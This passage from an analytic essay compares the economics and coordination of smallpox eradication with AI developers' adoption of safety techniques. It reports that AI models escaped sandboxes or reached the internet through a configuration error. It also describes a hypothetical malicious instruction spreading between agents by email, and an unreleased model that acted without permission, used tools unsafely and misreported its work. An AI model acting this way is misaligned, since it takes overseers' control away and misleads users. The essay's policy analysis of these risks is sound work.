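Accounts of the campaign differ on how much credit to give containment and how much to give mass vaccination. Lane argues that the shift to containment quickly sped up eradication. In Sierra Leone, for example, seven of 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to begin. In West Java, one district used containment alone, another combined it with mass vaccination, and a third did mass vaccination first. The results convinced Indonesian officials that containment was better. Lane also cites a colleague's view that rich countries could probably have eliminated smallpox by isolating patients promptly, without any vaccine.

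Mass vaccination continued after containment began. In western and central Africa, teams gave more vaccinations each week after the change of strategy than before it. By the end of 1970, they had given at least as many vaccinations in 12 of the countries as there were people. *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the same history, adds that good freeze-dried vaccine and the bifurcated needle greatly reduced smallpox even in countries whose programmes were not fully satisfactory, especially in eastern and southern Africa. There was also no clean switch from one plan to another. Henderson (2013) recalls building surveillance into the global programme from an early stage.

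Researchers cannot determine from historical records how much each method contributed. Nishiura and colleagues note that containment teams always isolated patients as well as vaccinating the people around them, and that researchers usually cannot separate out the effect of earlier vaccination. Nishiura and colleagues still judge that the combination worked well.

Mathematical models have not settled whether mass vaccination or containment works better, because their results depend on the modellers' assumptions. In 2002 Kaplan and colleagues modelled a bioterrorist attack and found that mass vaccination worked better. They assumed that health workers would find only half of each patient's contacts and that patients could infect others before they had symptoms. Lane objects that neither assumption fits the historical experience, and lists eight other modelling studies that favoured containment.

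Earlier vaccination probably reduced the number of infections that containment had to prevent. India's experience is good evidence that containment ended transmission where high vaccination coverage had not, but it is not evidence that containment would have succeeded without the earlier vaccination.

### What the threshold is for AI

Herd immunity to smallpox was possible because the virus had to pass from person to person to survive. An AI model can do harm without spreading from one developer to another, so for some dangers nothing short of universal adoption may be enough. If a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, or could escape its developer's control, a single developer without the necessary safety technique could cause a disaster, however careful its competitors were.

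Adopters can defend other people against some harms. If a careless developer releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software, other developers can use their own models to find and repair the same flaws. The number of developers who must adopt a technique then depends on how quickly the defenders work and how large their lead is. Defence will be much harder where an attacker needs to succeed only once or repairs take years.

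To see how the first kind of harm differs from smallpox, suppose that ten frontier developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18 percent per year. If nine adopt a perfect safety technique, the chance falls to 2 percent. Under the strict weakest-link rule, this large improvement would count for nothing, because the worst developer is no safer than before. But the nine do not make the tenth developer's model any safer, whereas immunity in 80 percent of a population also protects the other 20 percent from a disease with an R0 of 5.

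Adoption has to be full as well as widespread. With the same numbers, if all ten developers adopt a technique that removes 90 percent of the risk, the chance of a catastrophe is about 2 percent, the same as if nine adopted a perfect technique and one refused. A developer that protected its public products but not the models it used internally could also count as an adopter while leaving much of its risk in place.

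### The weakest link and the lag of open models

The harm a careless developer can do depends on how capable its models are. The weakest link is therefore the developer that has not adopted the technique and whose models are capable enough to be dangerous, which may not be the developer with the worst safety practices. A company can become the weakest link without becoming more careless, by training a more capable model.

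*Lessons and Benefits* counts 31 endemic countries or territories at the start of the Intensified Programme, with more than a billion people between them. There are far fewer frontier developers, and each can decide for all of its own models, so AI safety seems to start with an advantage. But the number of endemic countries fell during the smallpox campaign, to five by September 1973 and to one, Ethiopia, by late 1975. The number of developers able to build a model with a given dangerous capability is likely to rise as methods spread and computing becomes cheaper.

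Open-weight models could raise the number who must adopt much further. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones. If so, anyone might be able to download a model with a dangerous capability within a year of that capability first appearing in a closed model. The weakest link might then be a user who had removed the safeguards rather than a developer.

This lag is an estimate for models in general, and a particular dangerous capability could spread faster or more slowly. The largest models also need expensive hardware to run. A lead of several months may be valuable when others can defend against a harm, because leading developers can use it to repair software or warn people at risk. But the lag only postpones harms that one user can cause alone, so developers would have to use the time to find safeguards that survive publication, or agree not to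 publish models above a certain level of danger.

### Herd immunity and containment among AI systems

The closest parallel to herd immunity would arise if AI agents passed a malicious instruction to one another. An agent might read the instruction in an email, obey it and send copies to other agents. If each compromised agent would infect five others, and a safety technique blocked the instruction in 95 percent of the agents that had it, the smallpox formula would apply directly. About 84 percent of agents would need the technique, which would also give the rest some protection. The warning about clusters would apply too, since a company whose agents all lacked the technique could have a large outbreak even if coverage elsewhere was high.

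Most of the harms that worry AI researchers do not spread in this way, and even those that do may spread too widely to contain. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) simulated an outbreak among 5,000 people who each decided whether to get vaccinated. The outbreak stopped when each person had only a few close contacts, because those around a patient chose vaccination. When people had many contacts, voluntary vaccination failed to contain the disease, even though the overall risk of infection was the same. Smallpox was easier to contain because it usually needed prolonged face-to-face contact to spread. An AI agent on the internet can reach very many people and other agents, so there may be no small group around it to protect.

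Something like containment is more realistic for closed models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can suspend a user's account or withdraw the model within hours of finding a problem. It can then work out who was affected, warn them and check whether its other models have the same fault. These steps resemble isolating a patient and tracing their contacts, and a developer can take them even if other developers have adopted nothing. They work much less well for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

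Containment also depends on finding the problem early. Smallpox patients rarely infected anyone before they had a fever, and the rash then made the disease easy to recognise. A dangerous AI model may show no sign of a problem until it has done serious harm. That is closer to Kaplan and colleagues' smallpox model, in which patients spread the disease before anyone could see they were ill and it was better to vaccinate everyone in advance. By the same reasoning, universal adoption matters most for the AI dangers that are hardest to detect in time.

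## What countries and AI developers gain by adopting

Smallpox could survive in a single country, so eradication had to be worthwhile even for the country with the least to gain. The economist Scott Barrett built a model of when countries will eliminate a disease unaided and when they need assurance or payment. It can also describe AI developers, though they, unlike the countries, may lose business to competitors if they slow down.

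### Why voluntary protection stops short

Barrett begins with individuals in one country. Vaccination costs each person an amount c, which includes the risk of a bad reaction as well as the price, and an infection costs b. The risk to an unvaccinated person falls as more of their neighbours get vaccinated, and it reaches zero at the herd immunity threshold. People therefore choose vaccination only until the remaining risk no longer justifies the cost. If no infections arrive from abroad, the vaccinated share of the population settles at

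p = (1 − 1/R0) − c/(b × R0)

Voluntary vaccination always falls short of the herd immunity threshold if vaccination has any downside for the person receiving it, and it falls further short when that downside is large compared with the harm of infection. This gives governments a reason to intervene.

Governments, like individuals, are tempted to rely on others to vaccinate. When one country vaccinates more people, it sends fewer infections abroad, so its neighbours have less reason to vaccinate. Barrett concludes that countries left to themselves will probably control a disease too little.

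Eradicating a disease ends the need to vaccinate against it. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to vaccinate at a low rate or to eradicate. Countries that hold coverage just below the threshold for elimination pay almost the full cost of elimination every year, forever, when a little more effort would end both the disease and the expense. But a country can safely stop vaccinating only when every other country has eliminated the disease too, so each country's gain depends on what the others do.

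### Coordination game or prisoners' dilemma

Barrett distinguishes four situations. In an invented example to illustrate them, smallpox was endemic in ten countries and nine have eliminated it. The nine still vaccinate because the tenth could reinfect them, and each would save 2 if it could stop. The table shows how the tenth country's choice depends on what elimination would cost and save it.

| Situation | Cost to the tenth country | Its saving if others still have the disease | Its saving if it is the last | What it does |
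|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication costs more than it is worth | 30 | 9 | 8 | Refuses, and the world is better off |
| Each country gains by acting alone | 10 | 11 | 12 | Eliminates the disease whatever others do |
| Coordination game | 10 | 7 | 12 | Eliminates the disease if assured that others will |
| Prisoners' dilemma | 10 | 9 | 8 | Refuses, though the world would gain 16 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, elimination would cost the tenth country 10 and save it only 8, so it refuses. Its elimination would also save the other nine countries 18 between them, so the world as a whole would gain 16. If the nine paid the tenth country just over 2, it would gain from eliminating the disease, and they would still keep nearly 16.

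In the coordination game, the tenth country would save 12, so it needs no payment. But if the others kept the disease, it would pay 10 to save 7, so it needs to be confident that they will eliminate the disease too.

As other countries eliminate the disease, the last country's saving from doing the same can rise, because it could then stop vaccinating for good, or fall, because it imports fewer infections and so has less disease to get rid of. The last country may have the weakest incentive of all because, as Barrett points out, it counts only its own share of the benefit, although its decision completes eradication for everybody.

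In Barrett's model, a more contagious disease does more harm where it persists, which gives the last country that has it more reason to eliminate it. When that country's choice is in doubt, this stronger incentive outweighs the added cost of vaccinating a larger share of the population. Epidemiologists usually regard a low R0 as an advantage for eradication because fewer people need to be vaccinated.

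Barrett argues that a prisoners' dilemma between similar countries requires an outside body with the power to enforce elimination. WHO had no power to punish a country that refused. Payment can replace enforcement when some countries gain much more than others, but each potential payer would prefer that somebody else pay. In the example, no country would pay more than 2 to save 2, so at least two of the nine must share the cost. If one large country saved 10 by ending vaccination, it could pay the whole sum itself and still gain.

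### What smallpox eradication was worth

The United States was in the position of that large country. In Miller and colleagues' breakdown for 1968, eradication would save it $150.2 million a year. None of this saving came from avoiding smallpox cases, because the country had already eliminated the disease. Vaccination itself cost $92.8 million, and working time lost to vaccination and its side effects cost another $41.7 million. Checks on international traffic and delays to ships cost $14.5 million. The remaining $1.2 million was the cost of complications, including disability and deaths.

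India gained mainly from avoided infections, which are harder to value. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate of $722 million a year from the official history of the campaign. Lawrence Brilliant, who studied how India managed its programme, put the benefit at $150 million and the cost at about $17 million a year, including vaccine reactions and health workers diverted from other programmes. A third estimate of the benefit is lower still. All three studies conclude that eradication was a good investment for India.

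For the world, Miller and colleagues give an annual benefit of $1,420 million, of which $1,070 million went to developing countries and $350 million to industrial ones. To compare this with the cost of the campaign, one has to turn an endless series of yearly benefits into a single sum. Economists do this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year that people must wait for it. At a rate r, an annual benefit of B that continues for ever is worth B/r today. At 3 percent, the benefit of smallpox eradication is therefore worth

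$1,420 million / 0.03 = about $47,300 million

The campaign's benefits of $47,300 million, divided by international spending of $98 million, give a benefit-cost ratio of 483:1. The endemic countries spent another $200 million, and including that lowers the ratio to 159:1. The higher ratio makes sense if the endemic countries would have spent their $200 million on controlling smallpox anyway, because then only the international money was an extra cost of eradication.

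Published ratios differ for other reasons too. The discount rate makes a large difference, since at 5 percent the two ratios above would fall to 290:1 and 95:1. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* reaches about 450:1 by using an annual benefit of $1,350 million and rounding the international cost to $100 million. An earlier Barrett paper gives 90:1 without showing the calculation.

The ratios also depend on how Indian lives and health are valued, because the total for developing countries is scaled up from the estimate for India. If Brilliant's figure replaced the official history's and the total shrank in proportion, the ratios at 3 percent would be about 195:1 and 64:1, so the benefits of eradication would still have far exceeded its costs.

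Few diseases would bring such returns if eradicated. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed 43 economic papers. One of them used data from eight countries and estimated the chance that eliminating malaria would save money over 50 years at between 0 and 42 percent. Elimination would probably not pay for itself, but it might still be worth funding because of the illness it prevents.

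### Why endemic countries had not already finished

Many countries still had smallpox in 1967, even though eliminating it was a good investment. Barrett's explanation is that they had a motive to eliminate it but lacked the capacity. India decided on a national programme a month after WHO's assembly voted for eradication in 1959, but the attempt failed, largely for administrative reasons. Other poor countries also tried and failed because they lacked technical and managerial expertise. China, which was not then a member of WHO, stopped transmission without international help.

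A country that wants to eliminate a disease but cannot will accept vaccine, training and advice, while one that can but does not want to will need some further inducement. The endemic countries paid about two-thirds of the total cost of eradicating smallpox, which is good evidence that most of them wanted to eliminate it.

But a government may not act on its country's economic interest. Miller and colleagues quote Brilliant, who observed that India's health planners were busy with emergencies and competing demands, and that the long-term benefits of eradication "were not a great motivation". India would save money only later, when it could spend the $3 million a year that went to smallpox on other health problems.

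Ethiopia had a weaker motive to eliminate smallpox. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on the final stages of elimination campaigns, notes that famine was a much bigger problem there than smallpox, which circulated in a mild form. Ethiopia's late finish fits Barrett's prediction about the last country better than it fits his account of India, though a country where elimination is difficult may also finish last for other reasons.

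### Why donors gave so little

The behaviour of the rich countries is more puzzling. Eradication saved the United States $150 million a year, which was worth about $5 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. The United States could have paid the whole international cost alone and received 50 times as much in return. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, calculates that the country recovers everything it contributed every 26 days.

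The smallpox campaign was short of money throughout, even though Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that neither elimination nor its financing should have been vulnerable to free riding, in which each party leaves the cost to others.

Barrett suggests two explanations for this. The United States may have been reluctant to pay the whole bill because it hoped others would contribute and thought countries that shared the benefit should share the cost. The benefit was also spread so thinly within each country that nobody gained enough to lobby hard for eradication, though nobody opposed it.

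Barrett's puzzle suggests that payoffs alone are not enough to predict behaviour. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* raises the question of how much harder cooperation must be when countries' interests coincide less than they did over smallpox. AI developers' interests also coincide less, because they compete for the same customers.

### What a safety technique costs a developer

Unlike the endemic countries, frontier developers have money and technical staff. Some smaller companies may lack the expertise to apply a safety technique well, and the kind of help WHO gave vaccine producers could be enough for them. The largest developers are more likely to lack a motive to adopt the technique.

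Adopting a safety technique can require a developer to spend money or time, or to give up some capability. For techniques that address some familiar failures, the money may be the smallest sacrifice, given how cheaply Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked.

Lost time may be a greater burden. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

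The second pause also benefited organisations other than OpenAI. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Its disclosure led to corrected versions of Brotli, which also protect OpenAI's competitors.

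A developer may also have to give up some capability. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, or misreported what it had done.

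Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off "for anything regarding safety and alignment".

OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, which is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. But this sacrifice was smaller than it may appear. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and it continued to refine the underlying model for possible use in later versions. It was also under scrutiny because of earlier incidents. Releasing the model could have hurt its business, since many customers would have disliked an agent that ignored its instructions and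 misreported its work.

### What adoption returns

A developer that adopts a safety technique reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and may also get a more reliable product and avoid the cost of an accident. In the earlier example of ten developers, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the first to adopt a perfect technique lowers the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from 18.3 to 16.6 percent, and the last lowers it from 2 percent to zero.

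The last developer to adopt therefore contributes slightly more than the first. This is better than in disease control, where other countries' efforts protect the last country and weaken its reason to act.

However, a company may count only a small part of the benefit, because it can lose no more than it owns, while the harm to everyone else could be many times larger. Its leaders would have a much stronger personal reason to prevent a catastrophe that could kill them and their families, but only if they believed their own model could cause it.

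Uncertainty about the size of the risk is a greater problem for AI than it was for smallpox, because governments could count smallpox cases. A developer that estimates its own risk at 0.1 percent a year will expect only a twentieth of the benefit it would expect if it estimated 2 percent. The last developer to adopt a technique may be the one that worries least about the danger, much as Ethiopia was slow to join the eradication campaign because its form of smallpox was mild and it had more urgent problems.

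Rich countries that already vaccinated against smallpox could look forward to stopping once it was eradicated. AI developers that already use a safety technique could not stop in the same way once everyone adopted it, so they would gain mainly from the lower risk, which is harder to express as a budget saving than $92.8 million a year of vaccination.

### How competition changes the example

Suppose the ten countries in the earlier example are AI developers, and each of the others would gain 2 from the reduced danger if the tenth adopted. The tenth still pays 10 to adopt and saves 8. But while it refuses, it also gains 5 by releasing models sooner or selling a more capable product. Adoption would now leave it 7 worse off, so a payment must exceed 7 to change its choice.

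Competition matters even more if the tenth developer would save 12 by adopting. Without competition, the developers face a coordination game, and the tenth needs only assurance that the others will adopt. With competition, it would save 12 but pay 10 and lose its competitive gain of 5, so the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma in which adopting leaves it 3 worse off even if all its rivals have adopted.

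The world loses something when the competitive gain of 5 disappears only if the 5 was the value of a better product. In that case, the world gains 11 from full adoption instead of 16. If the tenth developer took the 5 from its rivals, they get it back and the world still gains 16. Universal adoption is worthwhile in both cases, and the other nine gain enough to afford the payment. But they would have to agree to give money or something else of value to a competitor that had refused to adopt when they did.

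If a safety technique handicaps the developers that use it, the competitive gain from refusing it may also grow as more developers adopt it. Refusing gives no advantage when nobody uses the technique, but the last developer to refuse has an advantage over all the others.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic has said that competition affects what it is willing to promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards models would need at each capability level. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause in favour of more flexible responses.

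Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy document also argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

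Anthropic is in a coordination game if it would pause once its competitors agreed to do the same, and in a prisoners' dilemma if it would still gain by continuing. Its refusal to pause while they continue is consistent with both. Telling them apart would require seeing how it responded to a credible offer from its competitors to pause together.

Public statements also cannot show whether AI companies need only assurance that others will act too, or face a prisoners' dilemma. Rai notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined calls in September 2026 for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. We would expect such calls from companies that need only assurance, but a company in a prisoners' dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down.

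A pause is an unusually demanding safety measure because the developer must stop improving its models. So Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence that competition discourages promises to stop, but much weaker evidence that it prevents developers from adopting less demanding techniques. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for published risk reports and outside review.

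### Whether safety pays for itself

Developers are most likely to gain from a safety technique when customers would notice its absence. Training on human feedback spread partly for this reason. A technique that stopped agents from exceeding their instructions without making them less persistent would probably spread too, since it would remove the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Each developer would gain by adopting it alone, so none would need payment or assurance that others would adopt it.

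A developer gains less from a safety technique when the harm it prevents would fall on strangers. A safeguard that stops someone from using a model to design a pathogen does nothing for most customers, and it may sometimes block a biologist's legitimate request. The developer still avoids scandal and possible legal claims, but if it thinks misuse is unlikely or hard to trace to its model, it may worry more about a competitor releasing faster.

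OpenAI's two training pauses show that harm to outsiders can still change a developer's behaviour, but both came after a model had already got past its restrictions. This suggests that developers are more willing to accept delay after a visible failure than before one, which is little help if the first visible failure is a catastrophe.

Rivalry is therefore likely to be the greater obstacle for the techniques that protect outsiders most, unless they are very cheap. But rivalry could also create a source of pressure that the smallpox campaign lacked. No group gained enough from eradication to lobby hard for it. A developer that has adopted a costly safeguard, however, loses business to competitors that have not, so it has a strong commercial reason to want the same safeguard required of them all, by law if necessary.

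## How WHO paid for and coordinated eradication

The smallpox campaign had no strong lobby, so it depended on a few officials who kept asking governments for money. It took them 13 years to get a serious budget. The decision was up to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, which usually meets once a year and gives each member state one vote.

### From a rejected proposal to a narrow vote

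In 1953 Brock Chisholm, WHO's first director-general, asked the assembly for about $131,000 a year for five years to start eradicating smallpox. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), a chapter of the official history, explains that WHO had mostly advised individual governments until then, and that Chisholm thought a worldwide campaign would show every member what the organisation was for. Delegates from nine countries, including India, Britain and the United States, replied that smallpox was a regional or local problem or that nobody yet knew enough. The British delegate warned that a campaign might be uneconomical and do nothing for WHO's prestige.

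Chisholm's successor, Marcolino Candau, wrote to all members offering help with smallpox control, but received only two requests for a consultant. In 1955 the assembly dropped smallpox eradication because it considered the goal unrealistic. The same year it agreed, almost without dissent, to eradicate malaria, a far more expensive and doubtful undertaking.

The Soviet Union missed these debates because it had withdrawn from active membership between 1948 and 1957. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, its deputy health minister, presented a long report to the assembly in favour of eradication. The Soviet Union had stopped transmission in 1936 but recorded another 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, because the disease kept arriving from Afghanistan and Iran. Zhdanov argued that ending the disease would be cheaper than guarding against it for ever. He thought eradication would take ten years, and the Soviet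 Union offered 25 million doses of vaccine.

Zhdanov's report also recommended a system from the English city of Leicester, in which officials found cases quickly and isolated them. This was close to the surveillance and containment that later proved important. The Soviet draft resolution left out the Leicester system and relied on mass vaccination.

WHO's staff then estimated that vaccinating the roughly 977 million people in the affected areas, at 10 cents each, would cost $97.7 million. The planned smallpox budget for 1960, including money for the Americas, was about $191,000. The assembly still approved the programme unanimously in 1959, which was easy because the vote committed nobody to pay. Nobody in the debate mentioned the gap between the cost and the budget. The resolution set no deadline and did not ask countries to improve their reporting of cases.

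The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* points out that the early plan left the cost and staffing to national governments. For several years WHO headquarters had only two full-time smallpox employees, a medical officer and a secretary, while its malaria division had 28 professional staff. From 1960 to 1965, WHO and its sister organisation in the Americas together spent between $76,000 and $188,000 a year on smallpox. By the end of 1963, governments had given the special smallpox account only $7,880 in cash.

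Donated vaccine was also scarce. In June 1963 WHO appealed for emergency supplies, mainly for India, and 15 countries pledged about 15 million doses. By February 1965 WHO had accepted only 6.6 million, because some vaccine had failed testing and other samples had not arrived or were still in the laboratory. India alone needed about 50 million doses a year. WHO's regional director for South-East Asia had warned headquarters that if India's programme failed, the blame would fall on WHO, "if not legally, at least morally".

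Even so, 29 countries and territories stopped transmission between 1959 and 1967, though the disease became endemic again in South Africa. The number of endemic countries fell from 59 to 31, and their share of the world's population fell from 59 to 31 percent. WHO headquarters knew little about this progress at the time. Governments reported perhaps 1 percent of cases, so Candau's annual reports were gloomier than the facts justified.

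Delegates became impatient, and in 1965 a Soviet delegate complained that WHO treated malaria eradication as a favourite daughter and smallpox eradication as a foster child. That year Karel Raška, a Czechoslovak epidemiologist who headed WHO's communicable diseases division, persuaded Candau to set up a separate smallpox unit. The United States promised its support in May.

Candau doubted that eradication was possible. WHO's staff believed it required vaccinating at least 80 percent of the population, and he knew from working in Brazil that nobody could do that in the Amazon. He also feared that a second failure, after malaria, would ruin WHO's credibility. So in 1966 he presented the smallpox money separately from the ordinary budget, as an extra $2.4 million for the first year. If the members refused, they would show they were less committed to eradication than their resolutions suggested.

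Each country's share of the request was small. The United States would pay $801,660, and it estimated that its own routine vaccination cost $20 million a year. Later studies raised that estimate to almost $150 million. Britain would pay $165,210, and it had just spent $3.8 million controlling outbreaks from imported cases. But many industrial countries opposed any rapid growth in the budgets of United Nations agencies. The assembly voted on three proposals for WHO's total budget, each needing a two-thirds majority.

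| Proposal | Amount for smallpox | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | About $1 million | 18 | 66 |
| United States | $1.4 million | 36 | 54 |
| Director-general | $2.4 million | 60 | 26 |

The Soviet Union supported the French proposal, so both superpowers wanted to spend less than Candau asked for. Nineteen developing countries spoke for the full amount, as did Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Candau's budget needed 58 votes and received 60, the narrowest margin for any budget in WHO's history.

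WHO's senior staff remained sceptical after the vote. They cut the smallpox unit's travel budget from $6,400 to $2,400, enough for about three trips, and its allowance for consultants from 23 months of work to three. Henderson, recruited from the American Communicable Disease Center (CDC) to lead the unit, said he might withdraw. He got the money restored with Raška's support. Meanwhile, two assistant directors-general had told the regional offices that they could spend smallpox funds on strengthening general health services, which could have absorbed any amount of money.

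### Where the money came from

All WHO members helped fund the Intensified Programme through the organization's regular budget. Some governments and private donors also gave cash or vaccine to WHO's special smallpox account, and some governments sent bilateral aid directly to other countries. The table uses figures from *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, the official history's account of the campaign's finances.

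| Source | Amount, 1967–79 | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| WHO regular budget | $33.6 million | All members; in 1967 the United States paid about a third of WHO's budget and the Soviet Union about a seventh |
| Cash given to the special account | $31.9 million | Sweden ($15.4 million), United States ($6.3 million), Netherlands ($2.6 million), Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation ($1.8 million) |
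| Vaccine and other goods given through the account | $8.4 million | Soviet Union ($3.5 million), United States ($1.3 million), Canada ($1.2 million) |
| Bilateral aid | $24.3 million | United States ($17.4 million), Soviet Union ($5.3 million) |
| Other United Nations bodies | $2.4 million | Emergency and disaster relief funds, UNICEF |

These amounts add up to about $100.5 million, slightly more than the $98 million the programme spent. Most of the difference is in the special account, which received $40.3 million and paid out $37.6 million. WHO had forecast in 1966 that the campaign would need $48.5 million from abroad, about half the final cost.

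The endemic countries spent about $200 million of their own money, twice the international contribution, but international money could buy things that local budgets could not. In western and central Africa, national governments paid their staff, and the United States paid for almost everything else except petrol and vehicle repairs. WHO covered these with small sums from its regular budget, which allowed the programmes to run.

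The table probably undervalues the Soviet contribution. The Soviet Union donated more than 1,400 million doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, compared with more than 190 million from the United States. Donors set the value of their own vaccine, which averaged $17 per thousand doses, but production in industrial countries cost $30 to $40 per thousand in the early 1970s. At that cost, the Soviet doses would be worth $42 million to $56 million. This estimate covers a longer period than the table, and Soviet laboratories may have produced vaccine more cheaply. Even so, the Soviet Union may have contributed as much as the United States, whose recorded gifts and bilateral aid came to $25 million.

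### Seven lean years and a late rescue

The special account received only $4.0 million in its first seven years, from 1967 to 1973, mostly as vaccine. It received $36.4 million in the next six. Bilateral aid covered more than half of international spending until 1970, then fell as western and central Africa became free of smallpox and India made more of its own vaccine. Total international spending dropped from $7.5 million in 1969 to $5.0 million in 1973, just as the campaign reached its hardest stage in South Asia.

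WHO struggled to raise money partly because it was appealing mainly to health ministries. According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, they sent about 80 percent of the delegates to the 1967 assembly. In rich countries a separate development agency usually controlled the aid budget, and the health ministry often failed to explain the assembly's request to it. Governments were also unused to giving WHO money beyond their regular payments, except for malaria, and many doubted that eradication was possible.

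WHO could not easily move its own money to where the campaign needed it. The regional offices received more than 90 percent of the smallpox budget in 1967, and only the director-general could transfer funds between regions, which he seldom did. By the end of 1970, smallpox in the Americas was nearly over. Henderson calculated that the region could use at most $300,000 of its $569,000 a year, and he wanted to send the rest to Africa and Asia. The regional director accepted the calculation but asked for something in return because he needed more money for malaria. Candau, the director-general, left the allocation unchanged. From 1972, WHO no longer set aside a fixed amount for smallpox in each region, and regional directors decided how much to spend on it.

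WHO's finance division gave the smallpox unit some financial relief by using unspent regional money. The African office did not spend all of its 1967 allocation and returned the balance to Geneva at the end of the year. The division used that money to cover costs that the unit had already paid from the special account, which left the account with a small cash reserve for emergencies. It did much the same almost every year.

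Donors gave larger sums only when the campaign was in trouble. In 1974, when India's epidemic proved much worse than expected, Sweden began funding the programme there, and it had given more than $9 million by 1976. The Tata Iron and Steel Company, Iran and the charity Oxfam also helped India. Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave more than $5 million for Bangladesh. In Ethiopia, the US Public Health Service spent nearly $2 million to hire helicopters, and the American aid agency gave another $3 million.

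Even these gifts did not end the shortages. In January 1975 Henderson complained that WHO had cut its own smallpox allocations by 29 percent while asking donors for emergency help. He had learned of the cut from the published budget. In February 1976, when Ethiopia had the only known cases in the world, he warned that funds for Bangladesh would run out at the end of March and those for Ethiopia in April or May. Fenner and colleagues found that staff had to appeal personally, and often repeatedly, for every contribution.

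Self-interest does not fully explain the late donations. Sweden gave more cash to the special account than any other country, although it had no more to gain from the end of vaccination than many countries that gave little. Its aid agency already had money set aside for India and Bangladesh, so Sweden may have given more partly because it could act quickly when the smallpox staff asked.

### Coordinating governments without power over them

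The assembly had asked WHO to coordinate all national and international work on smallpox, but WHO had no authority over its members beyond "moral suasion". For most of the campaign the unit in Geneva had ten people, four of whom were secretaries. Member states wanted to keep headquarters small, so WHO refused requests for more staff. The campaign never had more than about 150 WHO professionals worldwide, including consultants, while the national programmes sometimes employed as many as 150,000 workers. Most of the professional staff in Geneva spent between 50 and 70 percent of their time travelling.

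The first step in each country was an agreement with its government. The government drew up a plan of operations with WHO's advice, and WHO began buying supplies once the plan was ready. In western and central Africa, governments made similar agreements with the United States that set out the objectives and what each side would provide. Health ministries therefore had something to gain by taking part, although nobody could force them to carry out the plans. The ministries were often politically weak, and a government whose delegate voted for eradication in Geneva would not necessarily pay for it at home.

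Such commitments could be fragile. In December 1966, one month before the Intensified Programme began, India's government decided to end its five-year-old vaccination campaign, when the country was reporting more than a third of the world's cases. WHO could only appeal to the government, which agreed to a joint assessment in late 1967 and to a new plan. In Ethiopia, the staff of the national malaria service blocked a smallpox programme until 1971.

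Even this kind of persuasion could not reach some countries. South Africa no longer took part in WHO, and colonial powers represented Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. All three had endemic smallpox in 1967, but until the 1970s WHO found it difficult or impossible to communicate with them. WHO assumed in its plan that they would pay for eradication themselves.

WHO's regional offices sat between its Geneva headquarters and the national programmes. Each office's director depended on governments for re-election, and most offices were used to answering requests for help rather than starting programmes. The offices for the Americas and the Eastern Mediterranean appointed full-time smallpox advisers at once, and the South-East Asia office assigned two medical officers to the work a year later. The African office, which served the most countries and some of the weakest health systems,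 left smallpox to an adviser who also handled other diseases.

A question from WHO headquarters in Geneva to a national programme had to go through the regional office and the WHO representative in the country, and the answer had to return the same way, which usually took several months. Field staff therefore began sending copies of important messages straight to Geneva, and the smallpox unit there sent copies of its replies straight back. This broke the rules, but it let the unit deal with a vaccine shortage in Uganda in days, while a telex through the official channels took eight or nine weeks. The unit tried to answer every message from the field within 48 hours, and many field staff said this kept up their morale.

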